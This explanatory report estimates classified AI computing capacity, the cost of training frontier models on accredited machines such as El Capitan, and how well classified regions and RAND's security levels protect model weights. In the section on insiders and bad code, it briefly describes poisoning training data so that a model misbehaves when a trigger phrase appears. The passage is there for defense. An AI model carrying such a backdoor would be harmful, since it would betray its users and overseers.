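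A classified fleet of 2,200 GPUs, the lower of the two JWCC estimates, could serve all 100,000 chat users and still run agents for about 6,000 to 11,000 people. The 6,000 figure uses the H100 break-even rate, and the 11,000 figure uses 5,000 tokens a second. Both assume that agents use 100 times as many tokens as chat, that agent requests are queued, and that the GPUs do nothing else. If agents used 1,000 times as many tokens as chat, the same fleet could run them for only about 600 to 1,100 people.

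## Can frontier models be trained at classified levels?

An agency can adapt a finished model to classified data with a few hundred GPUs, which classified regions probably already have. Training a frontier model from scratch with 10^26 arithmetic operations would take about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. El Capitan, a nuclear weapons supercomputer in California, is the only accredited machine publicly known to be that large. A research program on the scale of a leading AI company's would need many times El Capitan's capacity. There is no public record of anyone training a frontier model from scratch on a classified system.

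### Four kinds of training

"Training" covers jobs that differ in size by a factor of several hundred thousand. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical model that has a trillion parameters and uses 300 billion of them for each token. It assumes H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed.

| Task | Example | H100-hours | Feasible on accredited machines? |
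|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model | 1 billion tokens of classified reports | 1,250 | Yes |
| Continued training on a large classified collection | 1 trillion tokens | 1.25 million | Yes, with a cluster of a few thousand GPUs |
| One full training run | 56 trillion tokens, or 10^26 operations | 69 million | Possibly, on El Capitan |
| A research program that makes one such run a year | The run and all the experiments behind it | 310 million to 720 million a year | Only at the low end, and only by taking over El Capitan |

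Memory, rather than speed, sets the minimum number of GPUs for a fine-tuning job. Adjusting every parameter takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 terabytes for this model, which fills 25 servers with eight H100s each. Those 200 GPUs could finish in about six hours, which would cost about $3,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Most of the expense is therefore in choosing the documents, getting permission to use them and paying cleared experts to judge the results. An agency needs far fewer GPUs if it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter.

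In March 2026, the Defense Department was planning to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train their models on classified military data. The Decoder reported that an accredited data center would hold the data and a copy of the model. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to get in. Officials wanted to test the method on unclassified data first. At the time, models on classified networks could process secret documents but were not trained on them. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the training could make answers more accurate for situations that resemble past events unknown to the public.

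By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the department had finished such a model. An intelligence agency could have fine-tuned a downloadable model on its own machines without telling anyone, so the absence of an announcement proves little.

Continued training on a trillion tokens would take 26 days on 2,000 H100s, which is nearly all of the 2,200 classified GPUs that JWCC spending could support if a quarter of it went to GPUs. It is also harder to do well, because a model trained only on intelligence reports can lose other skills. Engineers therefore mix in ordinary text, and afterwards they usually have to repeat the training that teaches the model to follow instructions. An agency would need the developer's help with both steps.

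### What one full run costs

The length of a run depends on its size and the speed of the chips:

GPU-hours = C ÷ (s × e × 3,600)

C is the number of operations in the run, s is a GPU's top speed in operations per second, and e is the share of that speed it achieves. An H100's top speed is about 10^15. With C at 10^26 and e at 40 percent, the run takes 69 million GPU-hours, or about 32,000 GPUs for 90 days. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the run costs $174 million. With a 25 percent premium it costs $217 million, and at the 2.08-fold price calculated earlier, which also allows for a commercial discount, it costs $361 million.

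The power requirement is modest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in data centers with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. At that ratio, 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the run would need 36 megawatts. Most of OpenAI's chips were newer and more efficient than H100s, so a cluster of actual H100s might need closer to 50 megawatts.

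The $2.50 price now looks low. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that large buyers pay $1.50 to $3.00, but Epoch AI reports that GPU prices rose about 30 percent in 2026. An increase of that size would raise the price to $3.25 and the commercial cost to $226 million. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1, a data center with the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. If all of that money were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.71 an hour and the run would cost $396 million.

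Forty percent efficiency is also optimistic. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. They assume much less for reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and learns from the results. If a fifth of the operations went to reinforcement learning at 10 percent efficiency and the rest ran at 40 percent, the two parts would take equally long, and the run would need 111 million GPU-hours.

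Newer chips reduce the number of GPUs needed more than they reduce the cost. A B300's top speed is about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the run takes 31 million GPU-hours, or 90 days on 14,300 GPUs. At AWS's August 2026 reservation prices, that costs $433 million in a commercial region and $451 million in GovCloud. A company that signed a long contract for 14,300 GPUs would probably pay much less.

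### How large are current training runs?

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on how the company trains its Claude models. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took under 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The total includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models took "considerably less", as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

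The 10^26 run is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a current frontier model, though many used less compute. But Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. He uses 3 × 10^26 as a working figure for Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger model that Anthropic may start training in January 2027. The next table shows what runs of those sizes would require, at 2 kilowatts per GPU.

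| Operations | B300s needed for 90 days | Power | Cost at GovCloud's reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 14,300 | 29 megawatts | $0.45 billion |
| 3 × 10^26 | 43,000 | 86 megawatts | $1.4 billion |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | 214,000 | 429 megawatts | $6.8 billion |

None of these fits within the estimated classified cloud capacity. The Defense Department could rent 9,000 H100s with all of its classified JWCC money. A 10^26 FLOP training run would take 321 days on those GPUs, even if they were all in one place. If Amazon builds its planned government capacity, a tenth of it could finish the same run in about 20 days.

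### Experiments cost more than the final run

Before a company starts a large run, it trains many smaller models to find out which ideas work, generates artificial training data and abandons some models altogether. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with everything that three companies spent on computing for research and development:

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
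|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

At these ratios, a program that produces one $174 million run would spend $0.8 billion to $1.8 billion on computing, or $1.6 billion to $3.8 billion at the 2.08-fold price. The program would keep 35,000 to 83,000 H100s busy all year.

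A government program could skip many experiments if a company gave it a working recipe. If copying saves that much experimentation, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to learn from, fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and the estimates for each are rough.

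Keeping up with the leading AI companies would cost far more than making one good model. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that pays for serving customers, but the annual rate is still about 70 times the yearly average for JWCC's Secret and Top Secret orders.

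### Could El Capitan do it?

El Capitan cost $600 million, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 AMD MI300A chips in the machine, each combining a GPU with an ordinary processor. El Capitan uses about 30 megawatts.

El Capitan's advertised speed of 2.79 × 10^18 operations per second is misleading for AI because it refers to 64-bit arithmetic, which physics simulations need. In 16-bit arithmetic, each of its MI300A chips can do about 10^15 operations per second, similar to an H100. El Capitan could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 65 days if every chip reached 40 percent of that speed, or in 130 days at 20 percent.

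Memory wouldn't be a problem, since each chip can use 128 gigabytes, compared with 80 on an H100. The network also suits jobs that use thousands of chips at once. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) lists a neural network program among the acceptance tests. The big simulations in the report used 2,048 or 4,096 of El Capitan's 11,520 servers, so they don't show how well a training job would run across the whole machine.

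The software would need work, because companies train most large models on NVIDIA or Google chips and tune their code for those chips. El Capitan also has only four chips in each server, while an H100 server has eight, so more of the traffic would have to use the slower network between servers. For a first attempt, 20 percent efficiency seems a safer assumption than 40 percent.

Counting only the machine's purchase price, the run would be cheap. If El Capitan lasts five years, that price works out at $0.31 per chip-hour, so a run of 69 million chip-hours would cost $21 million. Power, staff and the building are extra. The price also dates from a 2019 contract, before the AI boom, so a similar machine would cost more now.

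The government bought El Capitan to check the nuclear weapons stockpile through simulation. The main drawback of a frontier training run is that it would stop most of that work for two to four months. The machine is also meant to run smaller AI jobs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Scaling El Capitan ATPESC 2025* (2025) lists AI training among the reasons the weapons laboratories need so much computing. Rob Neely, who directs the simulation program that paid for the machine, promised "large-scale AI training and inference" on it, according to AMD's *El Capitan Takes Exascale Computing to New Heights*. The intended products include AI assistants trained on classified data, according to Livermore Chamber's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's El Capitan verified as the world's fastest supercomputer*. Training those assistants would mean fine-tuning or continued training, and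 El Capitan could do either in a small fraction of its time.

### Newer Energy Department machines

The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear laboratories through NNSA, has a mix of classified and unclassified AI systems:

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Classified? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | 44,544 AMD MI300A | Yes | On the classified network since March 2025 |
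| Tuolumne | Livermore | Undisclosed number, similar design to El Capitan | No | In use |
| Matrix | Livermore | 112 NVIDIA H100 | No | In use since 2025 |
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper | Yes | On a classified network since 2025 |
| Mission | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Rubin, number undisclosed | Yes | First racks due in late 2026, the rest in 2027 and 2028 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Rubin, number undisclosed | No | Due in 2027 and 2028 |

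Venado is large enough to serve o3 to three laboratories, but a 10^26 FLOP training run would take it about three years. Mission will be the next large classified machine. Its first part, Starlight, has two racks with 72 Rubin GPUs each, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026). Those 144 GPUs are enough for fine-tuning. Mission will replace an older simulation computer, so weapons work will take priority on it, as on El Capitan. Vision, the machine meant mainly for AI and open science, is unclassified, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

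The Department of Energy's largest AI plans are also for unclassified work. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs at Argonne National Laboratory for open science.

Slow purchasing makes it hard for any of these machines to stay near the frontier. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that pace, the record grows about elevenfold in the two years a laboratory might spend buying and installing a supercomputer.

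### Running a huge job behind an air gap

A full training run needs its GPUs in one tightly connected cluster. At each step, the GPUs work on different batches of text, then combine their results before any can continue. For a trillion-parameter model, those results total about 2 terabytes. A 90-day run with 500,000 steps allows about 16 seconds per step. Sending 2 terabytes between two sites takes nearly seven minutes at 40 gigabits per second, the minimum that JWCC requires for links to Defense Department networks. Faster links and methods that exchange results less often would help, but a provider can't simply pool spare GPUs from several classified regions.

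Breakdowns are routine in a cluster this large. If each GPU, or something it depends on, fails once in five years, a cluster of 32,000 GPUs will have about 18 failures a day. If each failure stops the job for 10 minutes while the software swaps in a spare and reloads the job's last saved copy, the cluster loses 12 percent of its time. Commercial operators have the same problem, but they can call in the manufacturer's engineers and send parts back for repair. A classified site has to rely on its own cleared technicians and a bigger stock of spares.

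Software faults are a bigger worry than broken parts. If the job crashes on an error that only the developer's engineers can fix, the whole cluster may sit idle until the fix crosses the air gap. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, each idle day wastes $1.9 million. Rehearsing the whole run on an unclassified cluster would catch many errors, but doing so at full scale would double the bill.

The training text is fairly easy to move into a classified region, since 56 trillion tokens take up about 220 terabytes and fit on a rack of disks. Reinforcement learning is harder because the model trains on web pages, code libraries and other programs, which staff would have to copy into the region and keep up to date.

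Few researchers know how to train a frontier model, and many of them aren't US citizens. Those who are would wait about eight months for a Top Secret clearance, long enough for their methods to go out of date. They would also have to work in a sealed building and give up publishing most of their findings, so some would refuse.

An agency can avoid most of these problems by training on public text outside the air gap, then bringing the weights in for a final stage of classified training. A new supercomputer can do both stages. LeGendre and Bertsch describe how El Capitan's first users worked on an unclassified network for months before the laboratory moved the machine to the classified side in March 2025, a year after the first servers arrived. A laboratory could use that period for the public part of a training run if it was willing to delay the machine's main work.

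### When do weights become classified?

Models can memorize passages from their training data, so a model trained on classified documents may reveal them. Under Executive Order 13526, new material that restates classified information is itself classified. The order doesn't mention AI, but an official who applied it to a model would probably classify the weights at the level of the most sensitive documents used in training.

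The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so copying a commercial model trained on public data into a Top Secret region shouldn't make the developer's original classified. Nuclear weapons design information may be an exception, because the law on Restricted Data applies no matter who produced it.

A model trained on classified data could also leak secrets within the government. Aalok Mehta, of the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, sees little risk that a properly isolated model would leak secrets to the internet or back to OpenAI. In *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026), he worries instead that a model could learn a spy's name and reveal it to a part of the Defense Department that isn't allowed to know it. Users with the right clearance might still not have access to the compartment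 the name came from.

Agencies can reduce this risk in two ways. They can train a separate adapter for each compartment and load it only for people with access. Or they can leave the weights alone and let the model look up documents, with the usual access checks on each search. Looking up documents is the better choice for most questions about specific facts. It also lets officials correct or withdraw a document later, which is very hard to do once a model has been trained on it. Training is more useful for skills that a few documents can't teach, such as reading an unusual kind of sensor data.

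Classified weights also can't go back to the developer's ordinary offices, so the company couldn't build the improvements into its next commercial model. The agency would have to repeat the training each time it adopted a new model.

### Should the government run a frontier project?

Some people want the government to go further and develop frontier models itself, or take charge of securing a company's project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in the well-known 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected a government project to start by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred leading researchers working at a secure site, because he thought private companies couldn't protect such powerful systems from foreign spies. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

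Supporters can also point out that the government can do things companies can't, such as testing a model against real weapons secrets. They argue that elected officials, not executives, should control a technology that could decide wars. Kaplan's disclosure helps their case on cost. Even at the 2.08-fold price, computing for a program that makes one training run of 10^26 operations a year would cost $1.6 billion to $3.8 billion annually, which Congress could afford.

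Cost is still a serious objection if the aim is to lead. Anthropic pays for much of its computing by selling access to its models, and its annualized revenue was approaching $45 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. A project with classified weights would have no public customers, so taxpayers would have to cover costs that companies now share with investors and millions of users.

Secrecy would also weaken outside checks. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic has proposed giving independent evaluators access to what happens inside AI companies, but a classified project could admit only evaluators with clearances. A government that owned the model also wouldn't need a developer's consent for any use. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans had some effect because the company controlled the contract terms. Critics of Anthropic see that refusal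 as a private company overruling the government, and so as a reason to want a public project.

A government project might also make an arms race worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would notice an American crash program and might sabotage it. Smaller training runs add to this problem. backslashN worries that if a frontier model takes only 10^26 operations, other countries can train one on unmonitored clusters. The government might then spend billions on a lead that lasts only a few months.

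So far the government has mostly chosen to partner with AI companies. The closest program to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which aims to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform", according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) puts the cost of its launch at $5 billion. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission Consortium* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October, NVIDIA, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others contributed to a $2.4 billion package of AI tools and computing credits for the mission's consortium. That money would more than cover a 10^26 run, but the mission aims to apply AI to science, not to build a rival to the companies' models.

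A government-secured project would keep more of the companies' advantages. The developer would own the model and sell it to the public, while the government helped with guards, background checks and counterintelligence. The weights could stay unclassified, and foreign researchers could do work that didn't require access to the weights. This seems more practical than moving a whole company behind an air gap, although the government would have less control over what the developer built.

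## Would a classified region help an AI developer protect its weights?

A classified region would make weights harder to steal, but a developer generally can't rent one just to protect a commercial model. Access depends on having classified work, and a model for public sale isn't classified. Even a developer that got access would lose most of the benefit once it put another copy online to serve customers. For models it hasn't released, a developer would probably do better with a private building that meets similar standards.

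### Who may use AWS's Secret Cloud for Industry?

AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which opened on June 30, 2026, is the closest thing to a classified region that a private company can rent for its own work. Amazon limits it to members of the National Industrial Security Program, through which the government lets private organizations, including defense contractors, federally funded research centers and university-affiliated research centers, hold classified information. The service is for "contractor-owned classified workloads", meaning classified work on systems owned by the company, not an agency.

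Customers pay for what they use, but AWS hasn't published the prices. MeriTalk reports that each customer gets its own tenancy, a separate space within AWS's existing Secret region. For now, the only region available is Secret-East. AWS guides customers through approval by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency and helps them connect a private line from their existing secure facility. Dave Levy told Konkel that after that, setting up a new classified environment takes days instead of months.

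AWS also offers up to $20 million in credits to help organizations move in. At the August 2026 commercial price in Ohio, all the credits together would rent about 55 eight-H100 servers for a year.

An AI developer would need a facility clearance, which normally requires a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor the company and show that it needs classified information for a contract. Some developers already do classified work, but that doesn't make their commercial models classified. If a developer brought a copy of a model into the region for a classified project, the region would protect only that copy. When OpenAI staff took o3's weights to Los Alamos under armed guard, the company was already selling the public access to the same model.

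Top Secret regions are no easier to enter. AWS lists private industry among the users of its Top Secret cloud, but only as partners in government missions. AWS works with Westway Services Group, which gives authorized partners access. Westway's president told AWS that cost and delay had "effectively locked out" newer companies. Westway's service may spare these companies from building a secure facility, but they still need a classified purpose.

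### Five security levels for weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organization RAND proposed five security levels, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
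| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Dedicated machines, software that makes weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated network, protection equivalent to TS/SCI |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state attackers. The levels are therefore informed judgments that nobody has tested against real attacks.

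For SL5, RAND recommends the same protection as for TS/SCI but doesn't think government accreditation is necessary, so a developer could build to that standard without entering the classified system. The Secret Cloud for Industry is approved only for Secret, a lower level than TS/SCI.

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, released a first draft of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It proposes an air-gapped company network containing "weight enclaves", smaller sealed networks for the weights. The complete standard will start from IL6 and add to it, so the group evidently doesn't think an ordinary Secret region is enough. It wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it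 within six months.

### How much of this does a classified region supply?

| Protection | What a classified region offers | What is still missing for SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Air gap, with review of outgoing data | A fixed limit on outgoing data, and separation from other customers |
| Vetted staff | Cleared US citizens run the region | Vetting and monitoring of the developer's own staff |
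| Physical protection | Guarded building, often to the ICD 705 standard | Shielded racks and frequent inspection of every device |
| Supply chain | Provider tracks equipment | Chips and software from a short list of highly trusted sources |

The region's main strengths are the building, the air gap and the government's background checks. A developer would struggle to match those checks, because private investigators can't search government records the way federal ones can.

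Sharing the region with other customers is a weakness. Even at SL3, RAND calls for keeping weights on machines that no other organization uses, and at SL4 it calls for at least a separate room. A developer that rented whole GPU servers would have those to itself, but other customers might use the same storage systems and network. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't meet SL4, though a specially arranged one might.

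Classified regions probably fall short most on supply-chain security. DISA expects classified infrastructure to be a close copy of the commercial version, so a flaw in a commercial chip or its built-in software is likely to be in the classified region too. Air-gapping makes such a flaw harder to exploit but doesn't remove it.

Classified buildings also vary in how well they contain the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a nearby attacker can sometimes use to recover secrets. Thiergart and colleagues want enclave racks that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, or ten-billionfold, as well as shielding around the room.

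### Insiders, bad code and stolen ideas

Guards and an air gap do not keep out an employee who has permission to use the weights. RAND estimates that a top-priority state operation has more than an 80 percent chance of bribing or extorting an insider or placing a spy on the staff. Those figures are for a typical target, so the odds should be lower against cleared staff, though some people with clearances have still spied.

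The developer has to limit this risk through its own rules. For SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights and no more than 50 have direct access to them on an isolated network. A cloud provider can supply tools to enforce such limits, but the developer decides which of its employees get access.

The developer is also responsible for its own software. RAND expects that popular machine learning platforms would fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other code. Training adds another problem because it regularly saves checkpoints, each of which is a portable copy of the model. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that common security standards don't adequately cover checkpoints or the heavy traffic between AI chips. One of the standards it examined, NIST SP 800-53, is the basis for FedRAMP and therefore IL6, so a region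 can pass its assessment with these gaps.

Training data can carry an attack across the air gap. Someone could plant text on the web that trains a model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area for screening, but they concede that current methods can't reliably catch a skilled attacker's work.

A rival may not need to steal a model's weights if it can learn how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the methods behind AI progress. A person could pass on some of these methods in a brief conversation, so a developer whose researchers work inside a classified region but talk freely outside it could still lose its lead.

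Classified systems fail too. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that foreign hackers frequently breach high-security government systems. But an air gap is particularly useful for protecting weights, because a thief can't memorize a terabyte of numbers the way they could memorize an idea.

### Three ways to divide training and serving

A model behind an air gap can't answer requests from the internet, and the draft SL5 standard allows no public-facing systems on the network it covers. A developer that also wants to serve customers over the internet has to decide which copies of the model to isolate.

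| Arrangement | What it protects | Effect on revenue | Effect on research and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every copy inside | Every model, during and after training | Ends public sales | Everyone who works with the weights must work inside |
| Train inside, sell a copy outside | Unfinished models and the training process | Delays each release | Training teams work inside, while the public service can use other staff |
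| Keep only unreleased models inside | The strongest models until their release | Delays or ends sales of those models | Restrictions apply only to teams using those models |

Keeping everything inside a classified region is safest, but no company that depends on public sales could afford it. JWCC's Secret and Top Secret orders equal an estimated 1.2 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue of nearly $45 billion, so classified sales couldn't replace the revenue lost from public customers.

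A developer could train a model inside a classified region and sell a copy outside it. This would let the developer keep its customers, but thieves would have an easier target as soon as the model went on sale. The region would still protect unfinished models, research code and models the developer decides not to sell. However, existing classified regions are probably too small for a frontier training run.

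Getting the finished weights out of a classified region would also be difficult. Reviewers have to confirm that outgoing data contains nothing classified. They can't do that by reading a trillion numbers, so they would have to rely on records of everything that went into the training run.

For a private SL5 facility, RAND instead proposes letting at most 50 gigabytes a month leave the isolated network, so a 1-terabyte model would take at least 20 months to get out. RAND makes an exception for sealed hardware devices that can run or fine-tune the model but can't output its weights. A developer could use many of these devices to serve the public without exposing an ordinary copy of the model. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device.

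Holding back only unreleased models seems the best compromise. If a new model would add 10 percent to revenue of $45 billion a year, each month of delay would cost $375 million. Six months would cost $2.25 billion, which is expensive but a twentieth of what the developer would lose in a year by ending all sales. The cost would be lower if the developer already planned to test the model privately for some of that time.

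Thiergart and colleagues argue that once AI can do most AI research, a developer may gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. A rival state would then have more reason to steal that model.

If the developer trains the model in an ordinary data center and then moves it into the classified region, a thief could still take the weights during training or find a forgotten checkpoint later. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the model inside the region as well.

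### Slower research and foreign staff

Strict security slows research in all three arrangements. Under the draft SL5 standard, engineers can't write and run code interactively in a weight enclave, because every program must be tested and digitally signed before it runs there. They can experiment more freely elsewhere on the air-gapped network. Each enclave must also fit in one facility, which may rule out training a model across several sites.

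No published estimate covers the cost of the lost time, but it could exceed the cost of the guards and walls. If a large developer spent $20 billion a year on computing for research, and security made that research 10 percent less productive, the developer would waste about $2 billion of computing a year.

Staffing may be an even bigger obstacle. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centers, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that a very high proportion of developers' technical staff are not US citizens. Companies may be unable to replace some of them. Thiergart also thought that US clearances take too long for the industry and that few leading engineers would move to a remote site.

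A private SL5 facility could avoid some of these problems. The draft standard lets a company clear its own staff, including foreigners, at five levels of sensitivity. Only staff cleared at the top level may enter the secure area without an escort. The network can extend to offices in cities such as San Francisco if they meet the same building rules. But Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against a determined state, and they suggest that developers may need classified contracts or new laws to get government help. A developer therefore has to choose between better background checks and a wider pool of researchers.

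### Cheaper protection on connected systems

A government region for unclassified work is the easiest upgrade to buy. RAND gives AWS GovCloud as an example of a cloud network suitable for SL3. At AWS's August 2026 reservation prices, using GovCloud would add about $18 million, or 4 percent, to the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations. GovCloud connects to the internet, so the developer's staff could keep working much as before. But moving there would meet only one of the many SL3 requirements.

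Confidential computing protects weights while a chip is using them. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected part of the chip, which runs only approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as an important next step, and it works on a system that serves the public. Its main weakness is physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial products aren't designed to stop someone who tampers with the hardware, and that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for some of their protection. Guards and locked racks can partly make up for this until chipmakers fix it, which may take years.

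Limits on outgoing data work best when few people use a model. For SL4, RAND suggests hardware that limits a protected installation's yearly output to about 5 percent of the size of the weights, or 50 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. One busy eight-GPU server would exceed that limit. If it processes 5,000 tokens a second, a tenth of them output, it sends out roughly 2 kilobytes of text a second, or 63 gigabytes a year.

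If the developer set a separate limit for each server, an attacker who controlled 20 servers could copy a different twentieth of the model from each and have all of it within a year. This may explain why RAND's experts argued so strongly about limits of this kind. Such limits are practical for a few dozen researchers using an unreleased model, but much less so for a service with millions of customers.

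### High-security data centers outside the classification system

A developer that wants more protection than these measures provide could use a purpose-built data center. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that SL5 facilities for serving models are possible with existing technology. They would use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components work as designed. This conclusion is more optimistic than the 2024 report's, but it covers only finished models. The facilities would have fixed software and limited connections, so the new report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

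The only published cost estimate for full-scale SL5 facilities is very rough. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND report, estimates that they would need "tens of billions" of dollars, and wants the government to own them and run them with private partners. Much of that sum could be the ordinary cost of a large data center. Amazon's government plan comes to about $38 million per megawatt. At that rate, $30 billion would buy nearly 800 megawatts without any extra security.

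Nevo would start with small pilots that serve models but don't train them. In an emergency, these could also house a model that turns out to be dangerous after training. A pilot could be quite cheap, since a few servers are enough to run one model for a small research team.

Delay could add a lot to the cost of a larger site. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data center a year late costs more than $500 million over its life. A slow security approval or a rebuilt room would have the same effect, although Carnegie's model doesn't cover security. At the same cost per megawatt, a year's delay to the 29-megawatt cluster needed for a 10^26 run would cost about $145 million. That supports IAPS's advice to include security in the original design, which is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

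Developers also need a standard to build to. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft analysis of AI data center security in July 2026. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley describes the draft as a response to the Trump administration's call for high-security AI data centers. The agenda for a workshop that month (NIST, 2026) included the SL5 draft and a separate RAND standard for SL3. None of this work requires a developer to have classified contracts.

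### What developers do now

Developers have been well below SL5. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, and that a few were perhaps adopting parts of SL4. This was an outsider's guess based on conversations with the companies, and their security may have improved since.

AI developers' public security commitments at about that time were modest. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI named no specific security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism more likely. Nevo blames competition, because a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that don't. A company also bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals its model.

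Developers have since shown some interest in going further. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, though that doesn't mean their companies have agreed to follow it.

RAND generally advises organizations to get the measures for one security level working well before paying for the next. A developer at SL2 or SL3 would therefore start by finding every copy of its weights, reducing the number of people who can copy them, and moving the weights to dedicated machines. It could do this in its existing data centers while it planned a sealed site for later models.
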